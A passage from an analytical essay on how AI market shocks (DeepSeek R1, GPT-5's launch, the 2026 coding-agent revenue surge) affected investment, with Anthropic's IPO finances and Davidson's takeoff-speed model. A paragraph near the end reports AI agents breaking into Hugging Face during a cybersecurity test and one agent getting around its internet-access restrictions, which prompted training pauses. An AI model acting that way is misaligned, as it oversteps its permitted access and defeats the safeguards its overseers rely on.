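But the figure covers only the final training of one model. DeepSeek said plainly in its paper that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. It also leaves out salaries and is based on the cost of renting chips for two months, not buying them. Patel and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, which it shared with High-Flyer, and that its servers had cost about $1.6 billion. V3's final training would have used about 4% of those chips.

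Amodei, who cites SemiAnalysis on the chips, concluded that DeepSeek's total spending was not vastly different from that of American AI companies. He runs a competitor and was arguing for tighter export controls, so he had reasons to play down DeepSeek's thrift. But his general point is supported by Epoch AI's later finding that final training runs made up a minority of research computing at two other Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, as they had at OpenAI.

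V3 also seems to have been roughly on the existing trend for costs. Amodei guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of capability was falling about fourfold a year. He also judged V3 to be less capable than the best American models of a year earlier, by a gap equivalent to about a factor of two in training cost. By those estimates, a typical developer could have trained a model like V3 for about an eighth of what those models had cost. V3's training cost was close to that fraction of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, which was a few tens of millions of dollars. Epoch AI, which does not compete with DeepSeek, thought the company was about six months behind the American leaders in efficiency.

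R1's price may have added to the confusion. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1. Epoch AI attributes most of this gap to OpenAI's large markup and DeepSeek's thin margins. An investor who assumed that the price gap reflected an equal difference in computing would have greatly overestimated how many chips R1 could save.

Even so, investors did not turn against AI in general. Taboga reports that an index of semiconductor shares fell by 9.1% on 27 January while Meta, one of Nvidia's biggest customers, gained 1.9% and Alibaba gained 2.9%. That pattern makes sense if investors expected AI to become cheaper for the companies that use it. As a rough comparison, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, at prices close to those of leading American models, Nvidia lost only 4.6% and rival Chinese developers lost the most. Taboga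 warns that other news affected both periods, but the contrast suggests that R1's low cost, rather than competition from China, caused most of Nvidia's loss in 2025.

### American budgets after the sell-off

Four of Nvidia's largest customers reported results within ten days of the sell-off. Microsoft kept its plan to spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in its financial year, and Meta kept the $60–65 billion budget it had announced on the last trading day before the fall. Alphabet then announced $75 billion for 2025 and Amazon about $100 billion. The four plans totalled roughly $320 billion, up from about $220 billion in 2024, although the companies define their spending differently.

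These budgets show that no company made a large cut, but they do not show that DeepSeek increased American spending, because executives had settled at least two of them before the sell-off. TD Cowen analysts reported in late February that Microsoft had cancelled some data-centre leases, but Microsoft said its spending plan had not changed.

DeepSeek's effect on products is easier to see, though smaller than it looked at the time. OpenAI had presented its reasoning model o3-mini in December 2024, and three days before R1 came out, Altman said o3-mini would be ready in about two weeks. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) nevertheless describes o3-mini, released on 31 January, as a response to DeepSeek. DeepSeek more plausibly influenced OpenAI's decisions to give free users access to the model and, in February, to show more of its reasoning.

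### Does cheaper AI need fewer chips?

On the day of the sell-off, Nadella predicted on social media that cheaper AI would lead people to use far more of it. He cited the Jevons paradox, named after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's consumption of coal. The argument depends on how strongly demand responds to price. If the price of a token falls by 90%, total spending on tokens rises only if people use more than ten times as many.

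Amodei thought smarter models were so valuable that developers would put all their savings back into training, a different argument that does not depend on customers. Suppose a new technique halves the cost of training a model that can solve 40% of a set of programming tasks, from $10 million to $5 million. Amodei expected the developer to spend the full $10 million, or more, on a better model instead of keeping the $5 million. He called the fall in Nvidia's shares "baffling".

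Demand for AI grew rapidly after January 2025. Taboga reports that weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many companies' models, rose from 0.53 trillion tokens that month to 7.49 trillion a year later and 58 trillion in July 2026. Use of the leading American companies' closed models on OpenRouter grew nearly fortyfold over that period, even though their share fell from 64% to 23%. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in the spring of 2025 to $82 billion in the spring of 2026.

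Taboga calls this the Jevons paradox in practice, but the figures do not isolate the effect of price. Models also became more capable, reasoning models use far more tokens per task, and some of OpenRouter's growth may have come from customers who had previously bought directly from developers. Patel and colleagues considered the paradox overhyped, though closer to the truth than the fear of a glut. Within days of the sell-off, they saw early signs that DeepSeek's models were pushing up the cost of using H100 chips. This is better evidence of an immediate effect on demand, but it covers a very short period. The later figures show that investors who expected demand for chips to fall were wrong.

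### New commitments in China

Alibaba reacted quickly, releasing its Qwen2.5-Max model on 29 January, the first day of the Lunar New Year, when most people in China were on holiday. 德闻 (2025), in a report for Deutsche Welle, took the odd timing as a sign of the pressure DeepSeek was putting on its Chinese competitors.

On 24 February, Alibaba (2025) announced that it would invest at least 380 billion yuan ($53 billion) in cloud computing and AI over three years, more than it had spent on them in the previous ten. According to Cao's *Alibaba commits US$53 billion for AI infrastructure in largest private computing project*, this is China's largest computing project financed by a single private company. It amounts to about $18 billion a year, less than 6% of what the four American companies had just budgeted for 2025.

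Alibaba's plan may have had other causes besides DeepSeek. EqualOcean's *Alibaba Announces CNY 380 Bn Investment in Cloud and AI* quotes Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, saying that the explosion of AI had far exceeded expectations, and reports that the plan followed rapid growth in Chinese AI and a symposium on private enterprise. Fortune's *Alibaba pledges over $50 billion in new AI and cloud investment* (2025) notes that the announcement came a week after Alibaba's co-founder Jack Ma was seen meeting President Xi Jinping. Many investors took Ma's appearance to mean that the government had ended its long campaign against large technology companies. Alibaba's revenue from AI products had also at least doubled year on year in each of the previous six quarters.

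A company with sales growing that fast would probably have expanded anyway. Still, DeepSeek had shown that a Chinese developer could come close to the best American models, which made a large investment easier to defend to shareholders. DeepSeek's most likely effect was to enlarge the plan or bring it forward, but there is no public record of an earlier budget to compare it with.

### GPT-5's reception and its results

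OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. According to Understanding AI, expectations were high because GPT-4 had been such a large improvement that competitors took a year to catch up. Many people assumed that the next whole-number version would bring a similar leap.

The launch also went badly. ChatGPT's new router, a program that sends each question to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model, malfunctioned, so many people judged GPT-5 by its weaker version. OpenAI had also withdrawn older models, and Futurism reports that users who missed their friendlier tone complained until OpenAI restored the models for paying customers.

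Critics soon took the disappointment with GPT-5 as evidence about AI in general. In *GPT-5 hot take*, Marcus, a longtime skeptic of language models, acknowledged good progress on many fronts but wrote that the model was "not a giant leap forward". Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* collects headlines from the same weeks. The *Financial Times* asked whether AI was "hitting a wall", and *New Scientist* reported that progress was slowing.

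The tests did not show a slowdown. GPT-5 scored 150.0 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), compared with 148.0 for o3-pro, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. The table compares GPT-5's lead over earlier record holders with the gain expected from Epoch AI's trend of 14 points a year.

| Earlier model | Released | Score | GPT-5's lead | Gain predicted by the trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
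| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 13.4 | 12.6 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 7.3 | 8.9 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| o3-pro | June 2025 | 148.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |

GPT-5's lead is slightly smaller than predicted in three of the four comparisons, but these shortfalls are about as large as the uncertainty in individual scores. Epoch AI also fitted the trend to data that include GPT-5 and its successors, so the predictions were not made in advance.

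On METR's measure, GPT-5 did somewhat better. METR's January 2026 table gives it a time horizon of 214 minutes, compared with 121 for o3, which was released less than four months earlier. That growth implies a doubling about every four and a half months, faster than METR's original estimate of seven months. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, called GPT-5 "somewhat above-trend" at the time, according to Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*.

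The AI blogger thezvi, in *GPT-5*, called the episode a "Reverse DeepSeek Moment", because much of what had made R1 look better than it was now made GPT-5 look worse than it was. The choice of comparison was especially important. Critics complained that they had waited more than two years for a small improvement, but much of the progress since GPT-4 had already appeared in GPT-4o, o1 and o3, which OpenAI released in the meantime. People who followed AI closely therefore saw only the last few months of progress in GPT-5, whereas ChatGPT had shown newcomers years of it at once.

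Casual users, by contrast, had rarely used reasoning models. Altman said that fewer than 1% of free users did so on a given day before GPT-5's launch, and 7% a few days after it. GPT-5 could therefore have surprised casual users as ChatGPT had, and according to thezvi, they used OpenAI's models more after the release. But there was no comparable burst of public excitement, perhaps because people already expected a chatbot to answer their questions.

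GPT-5 was also a poor test of whether larger models still work better. Altman said OpenAI could have built another giant model but lacked the chips to serve everyone who would want to use it. OpenAI instead made GPT-5 cheap to run. In *GPT-5*, Wildeford therefore saw the model as a bigger advance for everyday users than for AI research.

### August's doubts and autumn's contracts

Investors paid little attention to GPT-5 itself. They became nervous later in August, after Altman told reporters that investors as a whole were overexcited about AI, and after a report from an MIT group claimed that 95% of organisations had seen no return on their generative AI projects. On 19 August the Nasdaq fell by about 1.5% and Nvidia by about 3.5%, far less than on the day of the DeepSeek sell-off. It is unclear how much GPT-5's poor reception contributed.

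OpenAI announced or was reported to have reached a series of computing agreements over the next three months.

| Date in 2025 | Partner | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 10 September | Oracle | About $300 billion of computing over roughly five years, reported by the press |
| 22 September | Nvidia | Letter of intent for at least 10 gigawatts of systems, with Nvidia investing up to $100 billion in OpenAI |
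| 25 September | CoreWeave | Up to $6.5 billion of additional cloud computing |
| 6 October | AMD | 6 gigawatts of chips, with an option for OpenAI to acquire AMD shares |
| 13 October | Broadcom | 10 gigawatts of chips designed by OpenAI |
| 28 October | Microsoft | $250 billion of cloud services |
| 3 November | Amazon | $38 billion of cloud services over seven years |

In November Altman put OpenAI's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. The agreements were not equally firm, since a letter of intent does not oblige a company to buy anything. Some partners were also helping to finance their own sales. Nvidia, for example, planned to invest in OpenAI in stages as OpenAI installed Nvidia's systems.

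The largest contract reported in the press also originated before GPT-5. At the end of June, Oracle disclosed a cloud contract worth more than $30 billion a year, and in July it and OpenAI announced an expansion of 4.5 gigawatts. The autumn agreements therefore show only that GPT-5's poor reception did not stop OpenAI from reaching new agreements, not that it increased spending.

### Why disappointment did not slow spending

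ChatGPT's success was followed by a rush to release products and buy chips, whereas the two shocks of 2025 did not visibly reduce spending. If companies do respond more to good news than to bad, swings in opinion could raise investment even when opinion ends up where it started. Suppose one release leads companies to raise a budget of 100 by 20%, and a later disappointment would lead them to cut it by 20%. The budget would end up at 96 if they responded to both, but at 120 if they responded only to the good news.

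Two cases are not enough to establish such a pattern. A slowdown could also have gone unseen, because a company that had planned to raise its spending by 60% but raised it by 50% would still have reported record spending. And the executives who decided on the spending may never have been disappointed. DeepSeek alarmed shareholders and GPT-5 disappointed journalists and experienced users, but there is little sign that either changed the minds of executives at the companies building data centres.

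Long contracts and construction times explain why spending continued in the first weeks after each shock. If they were the whole explanation, new commitments would have stopped while old ones were completed, but OpenAI went on to sign some of its largest agreements.

Fear of falling behind can also account for new commitments. Pichai had told investors in 2024 that the risk of spending too little on AI was dramatically greater than the risk of spending too much, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta made a similar argument in September 2025. A company that thinks this way has a reason to invest after almost any news, whether to catch up with a rival's strong model or to take the lead after a weak one. DeepSeek's success looked like bad news for chip demand, but it also meant a new competitor. This explanation is hard to test because it fits every outcome, and executives have an interest in presenting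 heavy spending as prudent.

OpenAI's managers may also have known that better models were on the way. In July 2025, before GPT-5 came out, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had performed at gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. The ECI also kept rising after GPT-5, so ignoring the reviews would have been right. But private knowledge can also be discouraging, as when OpenAI was the first to learn that its very large GPT-4.5 fell short of its hopes. Partners such as Oracle may not have known much more than the public did.

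Revenue and the shortage of chips are the best-documented reasons. ChatGPT gained about 100 million weekly users between July and October, and Altman expected OpenAI's run rate, its current monthly revenue multiplied by twelve, to pass $20 billion by the end of the year. A company that can't serve all its customers needs more computing power, whatever reviewers think of its latest model. But revenue cannot explain the size of the commitments. $1.4 trillion spread evenly over eight years is $175 billion a year, almost nine times that run rate. OpenAI and its partners were counting on enormous growth, so they must still have been confident in the future of AI after the summer.

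Growing demand therefore probably explains why companies did not cut back, while fear of rivals and confidence in future models explain why they committed so much more. These factors would not necessarily protect spending if revenue fell short and lenders withdrew, as happened at the end of the 1990s telecommunications boom. In 2025, neither DeepSeek nor GPT-5 deprived the largest AI companies of customers or finance.

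## Coding agents and the revenue surge of 2026

Three months after critics took GPT-5 as a sign of slowing progress, a new group of models convinced many programmers that AI could do much of their work. Anthropic's revenue run rate rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May 2026. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose from 153.4 in November 2025 to 155.6 in February 2026, a little below its trend of 14 points a year. As in 2022, opinion changed faster than the index, but this time many of the people who changed their minds worked for companies that paid for each token they used.

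### New models in existing tools

A coding agent is a program that lets a language model work through a software task on its own. The program, or harness, gives the model a project's files, runs the commands the model writes and returns the results, so the model can find and fix its own mistakes. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex had been available for months by November 2025. Within two weeks that month, OpenAI released GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, Google released Gemini 3 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5.

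OpenAI designed Codex-Max for long jobs, which can exceed the amount of text a model can take in at once. When Codex-Max reaches that limit, it shortens the record of its work, keeps the most important parts and carries on. Willison pointed out that Claude Code already did something similar by summarising earlier work, but OpenAI claimed to have trained Codex-Max to work this way.

On the day Opus 4.5 came out, Willison noted in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult* (2025) that it had the same input and output limits as Anthropic's Sonnet model but cost much less than the previous Opus. The lower price mattered for agents because they use far more tokens than chats do. *November Inflection* (Fowler, 2026) describes the combination of Opus 4.5 and Claude Code as a key moment for programming. Programmers had already been using Claude Code with earlier models,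 so the new model probably accounts for most of the change. ChatGPT's release, by contrast, introduced a new interface to an existing model.

Models seemed to improve very little that autumn on one coding test and a lot on another. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix problems in real software, OpenAI reported 77.9% for Codex-Max. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September, had scored 77.2%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where models complete tasks by typing commands, Codex-Max scored 58.1% and Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.8%.

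### When people noticed

Many programmers took weeks to recognise the change. On 4 January 2026 Willison (2026) wrote that the new models felt like an inflection point. Five days later LeadDev reported that many developers agreed, and quoted the newsletter writer Gergely Orosz, who called the releases of November and December a "tipping point". The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote in late February that coding agents had basically started working in December. Fowler stopped writing code by hand sometime in late 2025 but did not realise it at the time.

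Some skeptics changed their minds. Chris Ashworth, who makes software for theatre lighting and sound, had occasionally tried AI tools for two years and thought they were garbage. In January he used Claude Code to build a polished lighting program in a few days, for an audience of three people. In March the computer scientist Donald Knuth announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved a problem he had been working on for several weeks, and that he would have to revise his opinion of generative AI.

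Willison collected most of these accounts under a label for the November inflection, so they leave out people who noticed no change. Memories of the timing are also imprecise. Both Willison and Fowler placed GPT-5.2 in November, but OpenAI released it in December. Records of activity are more reliable than recollections, and one supports these accounts. Tobias Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, contributed a little code to public projects in the autumn of 2025 and much more from December to February.

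Ashworth's experience suggests why opinion changed so abruptly. Someone who has tried a tool and found it useless has little reason to try it again until other people praise it. When they return, they see all the progress since their last attempt at once, much as ChatGPT's first users did with more than two years of progress.

Investors moved at about the same time as users. Anthropic announced on 12 February that it had raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion, with a revenue run rate of $14 billion, according to Axios' *Anthropic raises $30B at $380B valuation* (2026). In late May, Anthropic (2026) announced another $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. In 15 weeks, its valuation had grown to about two and a half times the February figure, while its run rate had more than tripled. Investors valued the company at about 27 times its run rate in February and about 21 times in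 May, which suggests that excitement alone did not drive the increase.

### How large the surge was

Anthropic published detailed accounts in October and November 2026, before its initial public offering. The table shows its quarterly revenue, calculated from figures in ABC Color's *Anthropic actualiza su folleto de salida a bolsa* (2026), Financial Express's *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026) and Arizona Daily Star's *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026).

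| Quarter | Revenue ($ billion) | Growth on previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | 0.4 | |
| April–June 2025 | 0.8 | 109% |
| July–September 2025 | 1.4 | 76% |
| October–December 2025 | 2.0 | 48% |
| January–March 2026 | 4.7 | 132% |
| April–June 2026 | 11.6 | 144% |
| July–September 2026 | 17.0 | 47% |

Revenue growth slowed throughout 2025, shot up for two quarters, and then fell back to almost exactly its earlier rate. It stayed near that rate in October, when the run rate rose from $71 billion to $81 billion, equivalent to about 49% a quarter. So far, the surge looks like a large one-time rise in the level of revenue, followed by growth at the old rate. If revenue had grown by 48% a quarter throughout, it would have reached only about $6.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The actual figure was 2.6 times as high.

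That comparison may exaggerate the effect of the winter, because Anthropic's revenue had already been growing much faster, rising 9.4-fold in 2024 and 11.9-fold in 2025. Amodei said in May that the company had planned for tenfold growth a year, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it hit a 30 billion revenue run rate*. The next table compares the run rates Anthropic announced with a path that starts from $9 billion at the end of 2025 and grows tenfold a year.

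| Date in 2026 | Announced run rate ($ billion) | Tenfold path ($ billion) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 February | 14 | 12 | 1.2 |
| 6 April | over 30 | 16 | 1.8 |
| Mid-May | over 47 | 21 | 2.2 |
| 30 September | 71 | 50 | 1.4 |
| 31 October | 81 | 61 | 1.3 |

By this measure, Anthropic was about 18 weeks ahead of its plan in May and about six weeks ahead by the end of October. Part of the surge therefore looks like growth that came earlier in the year than the company had expected. However, the plan does not show what would have happened with weaker models, and the slowdown of late 2025 suggests that Anthropic might have missed its plan with them.

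Run rates deserve some caution because companies choose how to calculate them and when to announce them. Anthropic announces its run rate often, as Willison (2026) notes, but its figures seem accurate. Its revenue for April to June, multiplied by four, comes to $46 billion, close to the run rate it announced in May.

Anthropic's competitor OpenAI has published no comparable accounts. Press reports put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue at more than $40 billion in mid-August 2026 and near $70 billion at the end of September. The second figure came from unnamed sources, and the gain is so large for seven weeks that the two figures may not measure the same thing. If the gain is even roughly right, some of Anthropic's slowdown came from customers choosing OpenAI, and demand for AI as a whole slowed less than demand for Anthropic's products.

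In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) attributes Anthropic's weak third quarter partly to models that users disliked and to the strength of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Astra received about 13% of the business spending on AI that the expense platform Ramp tracks, and Anthropic's Claude Fable received about 8% (Khaleej Times, *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation*, 2026).

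### A threshold in reliability

Willison thought the models had become "incrementally better in a way that tips across an invisible capability line". A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose that a programming task takes 50 steps, that an agent gets each step right with probability p, and that a single uncorrected error ruins the result. The agent then completes the task with probability

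P = p^50

Suppose also that a programmer would need four hours to do the task by hand. Instructing the agent and checking its work takes one hour. If the agent fails, the programmer loses another hour sorting out the mess before doing the task by hand. A success therefore saves three hours and a failure wastes two, so the average saving in hours is

3P − 2(1 − P) = 5P − 2

| Reliability per step | Chance of completing the task | Average hours saved |
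|---|---|---|
| 97% | 22% | −0.9 |
| 98% | 36% | −0.2 |
| 99% | 61% | 1.0 |
| 99.5% | 78% | 1.9 |

A sensible programmer would not use a coding agent that gets 98% of the steps in a long task right, but would use one that gets 99% right for every task of this kind. The one-point difference would hardly show on a test of single steps, yet it raises the programmer's use of the agent from nothing to many hours a week. The numbers are invented, but the pattern appears whenever small errors accumulate over a long task and failures have serious consequences.

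Real agents catch many of their errors, so 50 steps are less risky than the formula implies. The formula's p should therefore be the chance that a step leaves no uncorrected error, and better tools can raise it without a better model. For example, when Lütke used an agent to speed up Liquid, a Shopify program he wrote in 2005, the agent could check each change against 974 automated tests. After about 120 experiments, the program ran 53% faster.

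The variety of tasks and users is a bigger problem for the threshold explanation. A five-step task becomes worth delegating long before a 50-step one, and a programmer who can check results quickly will start delegating earlier than one who can't. With thousands of different thresholds, total use should rise smoothly as the models improve. A threshold can therefore explain why one programmer suddenly switched, but thresholds alone can't explain why so many switched within the same few months.

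Part of the answer may be that programmers do similar work with similar tools, so their thresholds lie close together. The praise in January and February probably mattered at least as much, because it led people to retest agents at the same time, including people whose thresholds the models had passed months before.

Alternatively, capability may really have jumped in a way that the ECI hardly measures. Karpathy emphasised the models' coherence and tenacity over long tasks. The programmer Max Woolf, another former skeptic, considered Opus 4.5 an order of magnitude better than coding models released only months earlier. METR's time horizon should capture this kind of progress, but its estimate for Opus 4.5 was too uncertain to show whether there was a jump.

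### Why customers spent more

In 2022 and 2023, ChatGPT attracted a large audience that mostly paid nothing. Willison (2026) reports in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit* that even in February 2026, only 50 million of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users were paying consumer subscribers. He calculates that a company charging $10 to $20 a month would need one to two billion subscribers for four years to cover $1 trillion of infrastructure. Spending by businesses that pay hundreds of dollars a month for each programmer could cover it far sooner.

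Pricing also contributed to the surge. Willison paid $200 a month for two subscriptions and estimated that the tokens he used in 30 days would have cost $2,180 at full price. Large companies had stopped getting such discounts. Anthropic moved its enterprise plan to $20 per user plus the full price of all tokens. A spokesperson dated the change to November 2025, the month Opus 4.5 was released, but it has applied to existing customers only as they renew their contracts. In April 2026 Anthropic also released Opus 4.7, which cost about 1.4 times as much to use as its predecessor. Revenue therefore probably grew faster than the amount of work customers did with the models.

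Most of the growth seems to have come from companies that were already customers. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as before. Total revenue in the third quarter was about 12 times its level a year earlier. If the two figures are comparable, customers from a year before accounted for around three quarters of revenue. These companies had already used the product, so their spending is better evidence of usefulness than a visit to a free web page.

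Still, a company can pay for a product before it knows what it is worth. Uber used up its 2026 AI budget within a few months, mostly on Claude Code. Its chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said that a quarter of the company's code changes had come through Claude Code, but that he could not yet connect this to more useful features for customers, which made the spending harder to justify. Willison thinks the press made too much of these remarks, and that a customer who objects to the price but pays anyway shows that the product is good. Both readings fit the facts so far. Revenue also measures perceived usefulness, although paying customers have more to lose from being wrong than users of a free chatbot.

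### What the money bought

Amodei said that revenue and usage had grown 80-fold in the first quarter of 2026 "on an annualized basis". *Anthropic grew 80-fold in a single quarter* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports his statement correctly, but its headline is misleading. An annualized rate assumes that the same growth continues for four quarters, so 80-fold a year means about threefold in one quarter (3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81). The plan for tenfold growth implied less than a doubling per quarter.

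Anthropic did not have enough computing capacity for this growth. Users complained about increasingly strict limits on Claude Code, and Amodei blamed the shortage on unexpected growth. In April the company agreed with Google and Broadcom on five gigawatts of capacity and with Amazon on up to five more, and promised to spend over $100 billion on Amazon's cloud services over the next decade. In May it rented all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, with 220,000 Nvidia chips and 300 megawatts of power. By then xAI belonged to SpaceX, Musk's rocket company.

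Of the three agreements, only the one for Colossus 1 could add capacity within a month, and it provided about 3% as much power as the other two promised. Getting capacity this quickly was expensive. In a filing that Willison quotes, SpaceX disclosed that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity at Colossus 1 and its successor. That is $15 billion a year, almost a third of Anthropic's revenue run rate at the time.

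The deal also did not add to the world's supply of computing, since the chips were already running. Anthropic said the extra capacity would let it raise usage limits, from which Willison infers that the chips serve customers rather than train models. A surge in demand can even temporarily reduce the computing available for research, if a developer has to choose between running experiments and serving paying customers.

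In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was 13 times as high as a year earlier, but its spending on computing and infrastructure was only 4.3 times as high. Training compute had been growing four- to fivefold a year long before coding agents became popular. Anthropic earned an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. In the third, it bought $5 billion of short-term computing, and Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, blames this spending for the company's return to a loss.

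Later growth in computing could be much larger. By November Anthropic had committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and related infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). It expects to incur $451.6 billion of this by the end of 2030, or roughly $108 billion a year. That is more than its October run rate of $81 billion, so it can pay for these contracts from revenue only if revenue keeps growing.

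Customers therefore financed only part of the expansion. Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash in the first half of 2026, their first positive result, as Nolan reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (2026). Over the same six months, investors agreed to put in $95 billion. Mowshowitz notes that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. Customers' payments covered nearly all of the computing Anthropic already used, and investors' money backed the computing it had ordered.

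Anthropic's commitments were still much smaller relative to its run rate than OpenAI's had been a year earlier. In November 2025, Altman put OpenAI's computing agreements at $1.4 trillion, about 70 times the run rate he expected by the end of that year. Anthropic's commitments a year later were 11 times its run rate. Lenders and chip makers now had much more evidence that customers would pay, although some were again helping to finance their own sales. AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC together bought $26 billion of Anthropic's shares when it went public, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

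### Limits on further growth

Anthropic's contracts do not guarantee that the chips and power will arrive. Its suppliers have to borrow to build data centres, and Anthropic warned investors that if loans became scarce or expensive, capacity might be "delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered". Anthropic also risks losing customers. Its five largest accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and Meta, one of its largest customers, has been looking to use its own models instead. In a Capgemini survey cited by Khaleej Times, 59% of executives at large companies planned to use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, more as AI costs exceeded their budgets.

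Investors became more nervous in the autumn. The Nasdaq had fallen more than 11% since early October by the time Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The company still raised $107.3 billion, including the suppliers' $26 billion, and its shares ended the first day 17% above the offer price. But the offer valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, counting stock options and similar claims, less than the $2 trillion investors had been discussing six weeks earlier.

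Safety concerns also began to slow development directly. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September one of OpenAI's agents got around restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI then said it would pause other training of its most capable models, and stop evaluating them or using them with outside tools, until it was confident in additional safeguards. It also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October.

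These were the first widely known cases of leading developers stopping training for safety reasons, which none of them had done after the open letter of 2023. The August pause lasted only two weeks. Even if every developer had stopped all work for that time, advanced AI would have been delayed by about two weeks, which is similar to the 1–4 weeks by which Christiano thought ChatGPT had brought it forward. The September pause had no fixed end, so its effect could be larger.

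Amodei has argued for a much longer delay. In an essay of 12 September, quoted in Moran's *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (2026), he wrote that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used the time to make AI safer. However, Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators on its own initiative but wants any slowdown to apply to the whole industry. Anthropic also told investors that it expects to lose to its rivals unless its models help build the next ones.

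Anthropic kept buying computing power through all of this. Its disclosed commitments rose by more than $5 billion between its filings of early November, two months after Amodei's essay, and $69.8 billion of the total falls due within a year. If developers agree to train more slowly, they can use these chips to serve customers in the meantime, but the chips will also create the kind of overhang that critics of the 2023 letter warned about.

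## Whether an investment surge makes takeoff steeper or only earlier

A one-time burst of spending makes takeoff steeper only if it comes while takeoff is under way. An earlier burst may even lengthen takeoff, because it can use up money and chips that developers would otherwise have added later. In 2023 Tom Davidson, working for the foundation then called Open Philanthropy, published a model that can be used to compare the two cases.

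### Davidson's model and the wake-up

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) measures takeoff from the point when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to the point when it could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that firms could profitably hand a task to AI within a year if they made it a priority, whether or not they actually do.

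The model follows the effective compute in the largest training run, which is the product of three factors:

effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Software stands for the efficiency of the training algorithms, and FLOP per dollar for the quality of the chips. Because the factors multiply, doubling all three raises effective compute eightfold.

Davidson guesses that AI able to do every cognitive task needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them. That is a gap of 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs), and he considers anything from 1 to 8 plausible. One of his arguments is based on the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3, whose training run was about 300 times as large. He guesses that going from 20% of tasks to all of them might take two improvements of that size, or about 5 OOMs. Comparisons of brain size and intelligence suggest only about 2.

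Spending on the largest training run depends on how much the world spends on AI chips and what share of those chips the run uses. The share can rise quickly because a developer with enough money can rent existing chips. But the share is limited, while total spending can grow for as long as factories and the economy can support it.

Davidson expects investment to speed up at what he calls wake-up, when companies and governments recognise AI's economic and strategic potential. He expects the inputs to hardware research to then grow by about 17% a year instead of 4%, and the labour in software research by 25% instead of about 20%. The share of the world's chips used in the largest training run roughly triples each year until it reaches a cap.

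The rise in the share has by far the largest immediate effect. Hardware responds slowly because chip quality depends on all the research money ever spent, and a few years of higher budgets add little to that total. Davidson calculates that the total's growth rate would take around eight years to rise from about 5% a year to 10%.

In his best-guess scenario, wake-up comes when AI can readily automate 6% of tasks. The world economy is roughly $100 trillion a year and about half of that pays for labour, so 6% of tasks is worth about $3 trillion a year. The model ties wake-up to what AI can do and gives beliefs no separate role.

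Real investors did not wait that long. When Davidson published his report in June 2023, he thought AI could readily automate less than 1% of tasks, yet Nvidia's data-centre revenue more than doubled that quarter. In autumn 2026, the reported revenue run rates of Anthropic and OpenAI totalled about $150 billion, a twentieth of $3 trillion, although revenue understates what AI could readily automate. Davidson also expected world spending on AI chips to double about every three years after wake-up. Hyperscaler capex has grown by 70% a year, doubling about every 16 months.

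A jump in perceived usefulness can therefore cause a full or partial wake-up well before the 6% point. A user of Davidson's framework can represent this early wake-up by lowering the threshold, but the framework cannot predict it. He acknowledges that he does not model investors' incentives and calls his assumptions about investment "hacky".

### The same surge at different times

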